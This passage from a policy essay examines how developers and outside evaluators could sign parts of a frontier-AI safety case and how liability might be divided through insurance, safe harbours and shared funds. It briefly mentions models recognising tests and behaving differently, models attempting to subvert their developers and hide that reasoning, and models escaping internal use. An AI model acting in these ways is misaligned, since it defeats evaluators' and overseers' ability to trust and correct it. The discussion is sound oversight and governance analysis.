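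Even if A and B are each honestly confident in their own claim, the whole argument could have a one in five chance of containing an error. The person who signs the release claim has to estimate that combined risk, even though nobody can measure the probabilities precisely.

An error in the argument does not necessarily lead to harm, since the model might be safe for some other reason. But an error matters a great deal when the safety case claims a very low risk. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the limit on the yearly risk of a catastrophe is one in ten million. If there is a 19% chance that the argument contains an error, the developer can meet that limit only if the yearly risk given an error is below about one in two million. None of the three evidence claims addresses the risk in that case.

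The claims are unlikely to be completely independent. With four claims that are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true would be 95% if the same hidden problem always made them false together, and 80% if no two were ever false together. Coinciding errors can therefore make the whole argument more likely to be sound. They become a problem when a developer has several evaluators check the same claim and expects one to catch what another missed.

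### Why a second signature may add little

B examined something else, so B's signature is not a second check on A's work. Suppose the developer hires evaluator C to repeat A's assessment of the capability claim, and that A and C would each miss a dangerous skill 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 1% of the time.

Now suppose that half of each evaluator's mistakes have a shared cause, such as a faulty test environment that the developer gave to both. Both will miss the skill about 5.3% of the time. C has roughly halved the risk of a mistake, but readers might have expected C to cut it by nine-tenths. A third evaluator using the same test environment would reduce the figure only to about 5.0%.

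Shared data can have this effect even if the evaluators never speak to each other. Ryan and colleagues note that two people responsible for safety may be connected only through a resource they both use. Their example is an AI tool that predicts complications of diabetes. Many clinics have contributed to its patient database, and the records of poorer patients have more gaps. A developer and an outside tester who both relied on that database could each conclude that the tool worked well and overlook the same poorer patients.

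ITPro reported that OpenAI gives its outside assessors access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including training data and monitoring systems. If a monitoring system failed to record a certain kind of behaviour, several assessors could miss it for the same reason.

Evaluators' methods can also share a weakness. If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, A, B and C could all be wrong at once. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds for when this should block further work.

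Sometimes one claim is good evidence only if another is true. Thezvi reports that Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's assessors, will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If a model could hide that reasoning, finding no recorded attempts would be much less reassuring.

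C would add more if it built its own test environment, chose different tasks and used data that A had not. Some sharing is unavoidable, since only the developer can supply the model. The safety case should therefore list what the evaluators shared, so that readers do not mistake two signatures for two independent checks.

### Four ways the case could fail

If criminals use the released model to shut down several hospitals, who has to answer depends on what went wrong and how the parties signed. They could all have signed all four claims, or each could have signed only their own, leaving the release claim unsigned. Alternatively, a lead assessor could have hired A and B and signed the whole case. In the table, answering means having to justify a claim or decision. Whether anyone must also pay depends on the law of negligence and fraud.

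| Failure | Everyone signs everything | Each signs its own part | Lead assessor signs the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer withheld results | All three, but mainly the developer | The developer for its silence, and A for what it asked | The lead assessor for what it asked, and the developer for its silence |
| A's test was too weak | All three | A | The lead assessor, and A for its own work |
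| The developer updated the model after signing | Mainly the developer | The developer | The developer, and the lead assessor if it had promised to monitor the model |
| Every evidence claim was true, but the inference was wrong | All three | Nobody as a signatory, but the developer for releasing the model | The lead assessor, and the developer for releasing the model |

**The developer withheld results.** Suppose the developer's staff had seen the model break into a well-defended test network and never told A. If each party signed only its own part, the developer truthfully stated that the released model was the one A tested, and the false statement is A's. The hospitals would then have to show that the developer misled A and the public by staying silent, which is harder than showing that it signed a false statement. The developer should therefore also certify that it has given the evaluators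 every relevant result.

If everyone signed everything, A and B would say that the developer had deceived them, but they and the lead assessor would have to show that they had asked for its internal results. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them afterwards. Such records would help an investigator establish what the developer knew, if the investigator could see them.

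**A's test was too weak.** Suppose A gave the model two hours for each task, although criminals could let it work for a week. If only A signed the capability claim, A alone is responsible, unless the developer imposed the time limit. This is fair to B but may leave the hospitals with a claim against a small nonprofit that cannot pay. If B also signed, it has to justify a test it may not have had the skill to judge. B could have paid specialists to review A's work, or signed without reading that work, as QinetiQ did with the Nimrod. A lead assessor has less excuse, because it chose A and could have asked about the time limit before the tests began.

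**The developer updated the model after signing.** Two months after the release, the developer trains the model further on programming, which also improves its hacking skills. The arrangement of signatures matters least in this case, because every claim was true when the parties signed and only the developer knew about the change. A and B answer for what they did once they found out. If A heard about the update and let the developer keep advertising A's signature, the hospitals could fairly ask A to explain why.

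It may be unclear which company "the developer" is. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for OpenAI's compliance with EU rules, while OpenAI OpCo LLC handles Californian requirements, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The identity claim should name the company that controls updates.

**Every evidence claim was true, but the inference was wrong.** The model cannot break into a well-defended network without human help, and the safeguards stop almost everyone who asks for help with an attack. But a criminal group splits its attack into hundreds of harmless-looking requests from different accounts, and its own hackers carry out the steps the model cannot. A tested the model without human partners and B tested one account at a time, so nobody examined what skilled hackers could do with the model through many accounts.

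If each party signed only its own part, the hospitals cannot point to a false statement. They can still accuse the developer of releasing the model carelessly, but A and B have kept their promises. If everyone signed everything, A and B must defend a conclusion that each had only part of the evidence for. A lead assessor gives the hospitals someone to question, but it would have prevented the attack only if it had looked for dangers that neither test covered.

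A mixed arrangement would probably work best. A and B would each sign their own claim. The developer would sign the release claim, because it makes the decision, and name the executive who approved it. An outside reviewer would read all the evidence and sign a separate opinion on whether the release claim followed from it. The reviewer would need to be paid for the time this takes, because the gap between the two evaluators' tests would not show up in their summaries.

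### What each signatory would have to do

Each signatory should begin with a scope statement listing what it examined, what access it had, and what it does not vouch for. A's might read: "We gave version 4.2 of the model 60 hacking tasks, with its safeguards switched off and up to two hours for each. We did not test it with human hackers, and we express no view on whether it is safe to release." A careful reader of that statement could have spotted two of the four failures, the short time limit and the missing test with human hackers.

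A scope statement is useful only if the signatory has access to the information needed to check the claims it covers. Homewood and colleagues list four kinds of information a reviewer might use: how a company says it governs itself, its written procedures, what its staff actually do, and technical information about its models. A could manage mainly with technical information, but the reviewer of the release claim needs all four. Developers have reason to be cautious about granting access, since Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. One precaution they suggest is to log which files a reviewer opens. The log would also show whether the reviewer had opened the evidence before signing.

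Signatories also need to tell one another about anything that casts doubt on another's claim. Suppose that while attacking the safeguards, B notices that the model has broken into a server that A's report suggests it could not enter. B should tell A and whoever is signing the release claim before any of them signs, and B's contract with the developer must expressly allow this. Homewood and colleagues point out that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior managers, though others may censor themselves. B may therefore hear about problems that A would not.

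Disagreement should appear in the safety case. OpenAI's pre-mortems would record its own staff's doubts, and a shared case could also include A's and B's. The person who signs the release claim should answer each dissent in writing. If A had written that criminals might combine the model with human hackers, the developer would have had to explain why it was releasing the model anyway.

People may hesitate to write down doubts that a court could later read. Ryan and colleagues recognise that lawyers will search a safety case for mistakes after an accident, even though it was written to prevent one. They favour a "just culture", in which staff can report concerns without fear of blame. They also argue that records can protect people who assessed the risks and followed good practice, by showing that they acted reasonably. This should reassure an executive who investigated a dissent and gave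 a sensible answer. But an executive who ignored one would not have that protection, and so has a reason to discourage written dissents. Signatories should therefore be able to add a dissent without the developer's approval.

Every signature also needs a date and a rule for when it lapses. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues allows a margin for improvement, which includes a limited amount of further training, measured against the computing power used for the original training. The safety case lapses if the model exceeds that margin. According to Blockport, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk.

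A shared case needs a more detailed rule, because an update may affect only some claims. If the developer replaces a filter, B has to test the safeguards again, but A's measurement of the model without safeguards still holds. Further training could undermine both evaluators' claims. A map like the York team's could show which signatures depend on which parts of the system. The developer would notify the affected signatories before the update, and their claims would lapse until they reconfirmed them. Whoever signed the release claim would have to review it after every significant change, since it depends on all the others.

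Finally, a signatory that loses confidence in its claim must be able to withdraw its signature publicly. Withdrawal would not excuse an earlier careless test, but it would warn people who had not yet relied on the claim. If A withdrew, the release claim would lose one of its supports, so the developer should have to restrict the model or find other evidence within a fixed time. Without this requirement, the developer could remove A's name from the published case and change nothing else.

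Evaluators might abuse the power to withdraw in a dispute over fees, and developers might avoid evaluators that had used it before. Requiring evaluators to give reasons would reduce some of the abuse. OpenAI already has protocols with its embedded assessors for settling disputes and publishing findings, and rules on withdrawal could be added to these. A public register would stop a developer from quietly replacing a signatory. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body for AI safety standards by early 2027, according to thezvi, and it could keep the register. But a body founded by developers would need a rule requiring it to publish withdrawals at once, including those that embarrass its founders.

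### If nobody will vouch for safety

A serious objection to narrow scope statements is that they protect each signatory without telling a hospital whether it can safely use the model. The hospital instead gets a set of careful statements about versions, tasks and filters. Lawyers would probably narrow these statements further with every new lawsuit, until the evaluators vouched for very little.

Requiring everyone to sign the broad conclusion would not solve this, because signing does not give an evaluator knowledge it lacks. Three organisations backed the conclusion of the Nimrod safety case, but none had properly checked the danger that destroyed the aircraft. If a hospital knows that A never tested the model with human hackers, it can at least ask the developer about it, or wait.

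As the objection says, the release claim cannot be optional. A regulator, or a customer with enough bargaining power, could refuse to accept a safety case unless somebody had signed that claim and an outside reviewer had given an opinion on it. The signer and the reviewer could then use the scope statements to look for gaps. They might still be wrong, since an outsider can miss the same danger as everyone else. If they refuse to sign because the evidence is too thin, the developer should gather more evidence or release the model to fewer people.

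## Proposals for dividing liability between developers and evaluators

A scope statement helps victims of a false assessment find out which signatory made the mistake, but they still need someone who can pay. An evaluator's fees are very small compared with the harm a model could do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) roughly estimates that auditing one AI system for a few weeks or months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper audit $1 million or more. Many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on money from the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

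Lawyers and researchers have suggested six ways to divide liability between developers and evaluators. Some settle who pays after a disaster, while others try to make assessments more reliable.

### Making the developer pay for everything

The oldest model for dividing liability comes from nuclear power. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, which covers most of western Europe, the operator of a nuclear plant must pay for an accident even if it was not careless, and victims generally cannot sue anyone else. If a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, the operator still pays and usually cannot recover the money from the supplier.

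The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), an official commentary, gives two main reasons for this rule. Without it, every supplier would need its own insurance against the same accident, which would be hard to get and would use up cover that the operator needs. Victims would also face long lawsuits over who was to blame. The operator can recover money only from a supplier that agreed to this in its contract, or from an individual who caused the damage on purpose, though not from that individual's employer.

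The operator's liability can be limited. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, the convention has set the operator's share at €700 million since 2022. Under a supplementary treaty, the country where the plant stands provides another €500 million and the member countries jointly provide €300 million, for a total of €1.5 billion.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar rule for developers of the most advanced models when a model causes a catastrophe or easily could have. Trout argues that developers are best placed to prevent such harm, and that having a single defendant would mean fewer lawsuits and cheaper insurance. The rule would cap developers' liability well above what they could be expected to pay from their own funds. Under this rule, an evaluator could test the most dangerous models without risking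 bankruptcy.

The main objection is that careless people escape liability. *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator*, an article in a European law journal, points out that test operators and consultants are not liable however much they contributed to an accident. Defenders of the nuclear rule reply that an operator helps to build its plant over several years and monitors every detail of its operation, so it should catch its suppliers' mistakes. An AI developer also knows its model well, but it hires an outside evaluator because others do not trust its judgement, and it may have little wish to catch a mistake that makes the model look safe. The contract exception would partly solve this, since a developer could require an evaluator to repay a limited sum for careless work.

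### Making evaluators pay for careless work

The law professor Gabriel Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, explains why reputation may not be enough to keep verifiers careful. A verifier that approves a dangerous model may lose its reputation or its licence, but one that is too strict will lose clients much sooner. He compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling securities could choose the rating agency that would give them the best grade. The nonprofit Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises OpenAI's policy proposal on similar grounds, because the proposal would have developers hire their own auditors without a government licensing system to protect the auditors' independence.

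Weil would require insurers that assess AI risks to publish their assessments and accept liability for false ones. The same reasoning could apply to any evaluator. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a forum post, suggests that certifiers should also have to put up capital before they can certify anyone. Losing that deposit is a stronger threat than losing possible future fees, and victims could claim the deposit.

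But a nonprofit might be unable to raise the deposit. The work could then go to large consulting firms, some of which have other business with the developers. Evaluators that stayed might also write reports too cautious for anyone to rely on. Legislators could reduce both problems by limiting an evaluator's liability to a multiple of its fee, except in cases of fraud.

### Protecting certified developers from some claims

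*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a safe harbour for developers. The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers against them every year. Developers could choose whether to take part. If somebody misused a certified developer's model, victims could not sue the developer for the resulting injuries or property damage. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if a model escaped while the developer was using it internally.

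Ball compares AI to telephones and electricity. People who lose money to a telephone fraudster cannot sue the telephone company, and he expects AI to become just as basic to the economy. He also worries that victims will sue the richest company rather than the one most at fault. His example is Manus, a software agent that a Chinese start-up built using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus hurt someone, Anthropic would be by far the easiest company to sue, even if it had contributed little to the harm.

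The comparison with telephones is weak because a telephone only carries a fraudster's words, whereas an AI model can write the malicious software and run the attack. Weil objects that a safe harbour gives a developer a reason to do only what its certificate requires, while liability for harm would give it a reason to look for any precaution worth its cost.

Ball says the government could deter lax certification by revoking a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. Careful companies would therefore avoid a lenient certifier. Ball calls this "a blunt instrument", and officials might hesitate to expose several large companies to lawsuits because of one company's accident. He also says the safe harbour could be limited to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage.

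Ball does not say whether victims could sue the certifier. If they could, a safe harbour for the developer would make a small certifier the obvious defendant.

### Putting an insurer's money at risk

Weil's main proposal is to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would judge how risky a developer was, perhaps by hiring an independent evaluator, and set the premium. It would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the client if it charged too much. It could also refuse to renew a policy until the developer fixed a problem. The government would set the minimum cover and check that the insurer could pay claims, but would not need to judge the models itself.

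Weil's precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical goods and many other products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest tests because they had to pay when buildings burned down. An AI evaluator working for an insurer would also have a client that wanted to know about dangers, whereas a developer paying for an evaluation usually hopes for a favourable report.

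The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in Lawfare, partly from the history of cyber insurance, that insurers were unlikely to price AI cover in a way that encouraged companies to reduce their risks. In a reply published by the Institute for Law & AI, a writer who works for an AI insurance start-up used the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, but the owner gets only part of the benefit. An insurer that covers the whole street gets most of it, so it has more reason to pay for research and better safety rules.

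Insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that a developer has no reason to buy cover for harm it will never have to pay for. Even if the law required insurance, its price would not reflect harm that a safe harbour excluded from liability. A government that adopted Ball's safe harbour in full could not expect insurers to discipline developers over misuse.

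### Sharing the loss among rivals

Weil accepts that no insurer could cover the worst disasters. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States about $16 trillion, more than any company could pay. He proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, all the other frontier developers should cover the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a regulator could estimate from its computing power and its revenue from AI.

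This would give victims more money and each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. A developer that found a better way to control its models would want to share it, because a rival's accident could cost it billions. Friedman notes that many of the largest American law firms insure one another even though they compete for clients. American nuclear law goes further and can require the operators of every licensed reactor to contribute after an accident at one of them.

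One objection is that careful developers would pay for careless ones. Friedman answers that safer companies would pay smaller shares, but computing power and revenue are poor measures of care, so a large, cautious developer could pay far more than a small, reckless one. The developers would also need a way to inspect each other. Ball warns that companies may break competition law by sharing safety information directly, so an independent body might have to carry out the inspections.

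### Inspecting the auditors

Brundage and colleagues focus on preventing false assessments. Ball, Weil and Trout are among the co-authors, although co-authorship does not imply support for every part of the paper. The paper recommends an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the American regulator of financial auditors. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

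They also want each audit to state how far readers can trust it, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These range from a level at which the auditor largely accepts what the developer says to one at which the auditor assumes that the developer may be trying to cheat.

| Level | How the audit works | What the auditor could claim | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks or a few months testing one system, with some internal documents | "We found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack" | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
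| AAL-2 | Months of testing, staff interviews and a wider range of documents | "We repeated the developer's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules" | Problems in systems it did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years of monitoring, with the right to examine anything | "We can see all major training runs, and none above the agreed size was hidden" | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
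| AAL-4 | Constant checks by independent teams, including of the hardware | "The developer kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers. They thought the two higher levels might become possible in 2027 if investment began soon.

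The levels could help a court decide what an evaluator had taken responsibility for. If a developer hid a dangerous model, an AAL-1 auditor could say that it had never claimed to look for hidden models, while an AAL-3 auditor would have to explain how it had missed one. The levels also make clear that a favourable report on one product is not a judgement on the whole company. An auditor might correctly find a developer's public chatbot safe while its staff were using a more powerful model with fewer safeguards.

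Weil doubts that a government able to supervise the verifiers properly would need them, since it would already have the expertise to judge the models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) goes further and proposes that the government examine every major developer itself. Private verifiers might help, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Brundage and colleagues would reply that a nonprofit can adapt faster than a government agency. Checking a sample of an auditor's files also takes fewer specialists than repeating every audit. But an inspector can find a weakness without getting it fixed, as the French regulator's repeated warnings to Mazars showed.

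### A false assessment and a $50 billion loss

Suppose a large developer and a small nonprofit evaluator state that a model's safeguards will stop criminals from using it for cyberattacks. The evaluator's test was careless, and the developer carelessly accepted the result. Criminals use the model to shut down hospitals and power companies, causing $50 billion in losses. The developer can pay $20 billion and the evaluator $5 million, including any insurance it has.

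Where a proposal requires the developer to carry insurance, the assumed policy is $10 billion on top of the developer's own funds. The World Nuclear Association reports that insurers have suggested they could offer the nuclear industry $10 billion to $15 billion of extra cover for catastrophic accidents, so the figure is not absurd. Victims are also assumed to be able to sue the evaluator unless the proposal protects it.

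| Proposal | Who pays | Victims receive | Effect on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone is liable and must insure | Developer $20 billion, insurer $10 billion | $30 billion | Pays nothing unless its contract requires it to |
| Evaluator is liable too | Developer $20 billion, evaluator $5 million | $20.005 billion | Bankrupt |
| Certified developer has a full safe harbour | Evaluator $5 million | $5 million | Bankrupt |
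| Developer must insure | Developer $20 billion, insurer $10 billion, evaluator $5 million | $30.005 billion | Bankrupt |
| Frontier developers share the excess | Developer $20 billion, its rivals and the evaluator the rest | $50 billion | Bankrupt |
| Public overseer inspects auditors | Developer $20 billion, evaluator $5 million | $20.005 billion | Bankrupt, and may lose its accreditation |

The evaluator's entire wealth covers only one ten-thousandth of the loss. Since that would hardly help the victims, making the evaluator liable can be justified only if it makes evaluators more careful.

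The result under the safe harbour depends on its terms. The victims could recover $20 billion from the developer if the protection ended at $500 million of damage, or if they proved that the developer had been grossly negligent. A low cap could affect the result under the first proposal just as much. Under the European nuclear limits, for example, the victims would receive only €1.5 billion, including the governments' contributions.

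Only shared liability compensates the victims in full, provided the rivals can pay. If the rivals together owed $30 billion, a company with 40% of the group's measured risk would owe $12 billion. After an AI catastrophe, investors might sell shares in every AI developer, making it harder for the rivals to raise the money.

A government could combine several of the proposals. For example, it could make only developers liable. If an accident then caused $50 billion in damage, the insurer could pay the first $10 billion, the developer $20 billion and its rivals the remaining $20 billion. The victims would be fully compensated and the evaluator would stay in business, though an overseer could still withdraw its accreditation for carelessness.

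### Careful evaluators or no evaluators

Supporters of making evaluators liable expect the threat of paying damages to make them more careful. Others would hold only the developer liable because they think this threat would mainly keep useful people out of the field. Both effects are real, and it takes less liability to keep a small organisation out.

Suppose an evaluator with $5 million in assets makes a $50,000 profit on a $500,000 audit. A 2% chance of a claim that takes all its assets is an expected loss of $100,000, so the audit is no longer worth doing. Raising the possible claim to $50 billion would not make the evaluator more careful, since it has only $5 million to lose. Capping its liability at three times its fee, or $1.5 million, would reduce the expected loss to $30,000. The evaluator could then afford to do the work and would still have a strong reason to check its results.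 METR, which takes no fee, would need a fixed cap instead.

Evidence from other industries supports arguments both for and against liability. Ball describes how uncertainty about lawsuits in the 1980s left American vaccine makers, day-care providers and towns struggling to get insurance. The rating agencies before 2008 suggest that assessors may grade too generously when they depend on the companies they grade and have little to lose by it. Neither example involves small nonprofits whose staff chose the work because they worry about AI. Such people may need less financial pressure to be careful, but the threat of ruin could still make them stop doing the work.

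### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

Weil points out that insurers covered satellites before any had failed and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Insurers only need a price at which they will accept the risk, and they can charge more when they are unsure. They already sell some AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and Lloyd's underwriters back policies for losses caused by chatbots' mistakes.

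Three other insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Even an ordinary claim can be large. An American solar-panel installer sued Google for $110 million, saying that false search results had cost it $24 million in sales in one year.

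Rare disasters are harder to price because insurers learn so little from years without a claim. Suppose an insurer offers a $10 billion policy and does not know whether the yearly chance of a full claim is 0.1% or 1%. The fair yearly price, before costs and profit, is $10 million in the first case and $100 million in the second. Ten years without a claim would barely help the insurer tell which risk it faces, because that would happen 99% of the time at the lower risk and 90% of the time at the higher one.

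Trout expects insurers to make up for missing data by studying how accidents could happen and inspecting developers closely. American nuclear insurers send specialist engineers into power plants. Utilities must also join an industry body to get some of their insurance, and that body once forced out a chief executive by telling the company's board and the regulator about warnings the company had ignored. These examples are good evidence that insurance can support serious inspections, though nuclear plants change much more slowly than AI models and the government also regulates the plants closely.

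Insurance against cyberattacks is a less encouraging example. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a market that took about 20 years to mature, and in which insurers never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security. AI insurers have the same problem, because they often cannot see which models a customer uses or whether its safeguards exist. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification could supply this information. If so, insurers would need access to good evaluators before they could help improve evaluators.

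The authors disagree less about the worst losses. Weil expects premiums to reflect likely harms but not extreme ones, because an insurer has no reason to charge for losses beyond the point where it would go bankrupt. Losses from a nuclear accident can far exceed the liability limits. By late 2025, people evacuated after the Fukushima accident had received more than ¥11 trillion, about 40 times the €1.5 billion available under the European rules, which do not apply in Japan.

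Several researchers therefore want the government to cover part of the risk. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry fund for smaller recurring losses, and federal cover for extreme ones. In a second paper, Trout (2024) suggests charging developers a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power it uses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes instead that investors set money aside in return for regular payments from the developer, and lose it if a defined catastrophe occurs. Any of these schemes would need a clear definition of a catastrophe, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that the parties may dispute what counts as an AI incident. An attack by human hackers who used a model for part of the work would be hard to classify.

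### Whether a certificate should reduce liability

Ball and Weil differ most on this point. Ball thinks the threat of unpredictable lawsuits could seriously delay American AI development, and that specialists would write better safety rules than judges and juries. He cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the compensation awarded in American injury lawsuits, compared with 85% under the US vaccine injury scheme. But that scheme pays people harmed by vaccines, whereas Ball's safe harbour would take away a claim without creating a compensation fund to replace it.

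Weil and Arnold reply that a developer can already cite its good practices as evidence of reasonable care. They argue that nobody knows enough about AI risks, or about which precautions work, to treat a certificate as a substitute for liability. The PIP breast implant case supports their caution, because the manufacturer kept its certificate for years while using an unapproved gel.

Legislators have so far preferred weaker protection. California's legislators removed the presumption of reasonable care from SB 813 before the governor signed it in September 2026. Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in 2026 that lets the state approve up to five verifiers. According to Weil, their certificates would help developers in court without fully protecting them. It is too early to know whether either law will make developers safer.

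Ball would let developers choose between certification and ordinary liability, and treat their choices as a test of which system works better. That would show which system developers prefer, but not which one causes less harm. People injured by a misused model would have had no say in the choice, yet they would lose their claims if the certificate was wrong.
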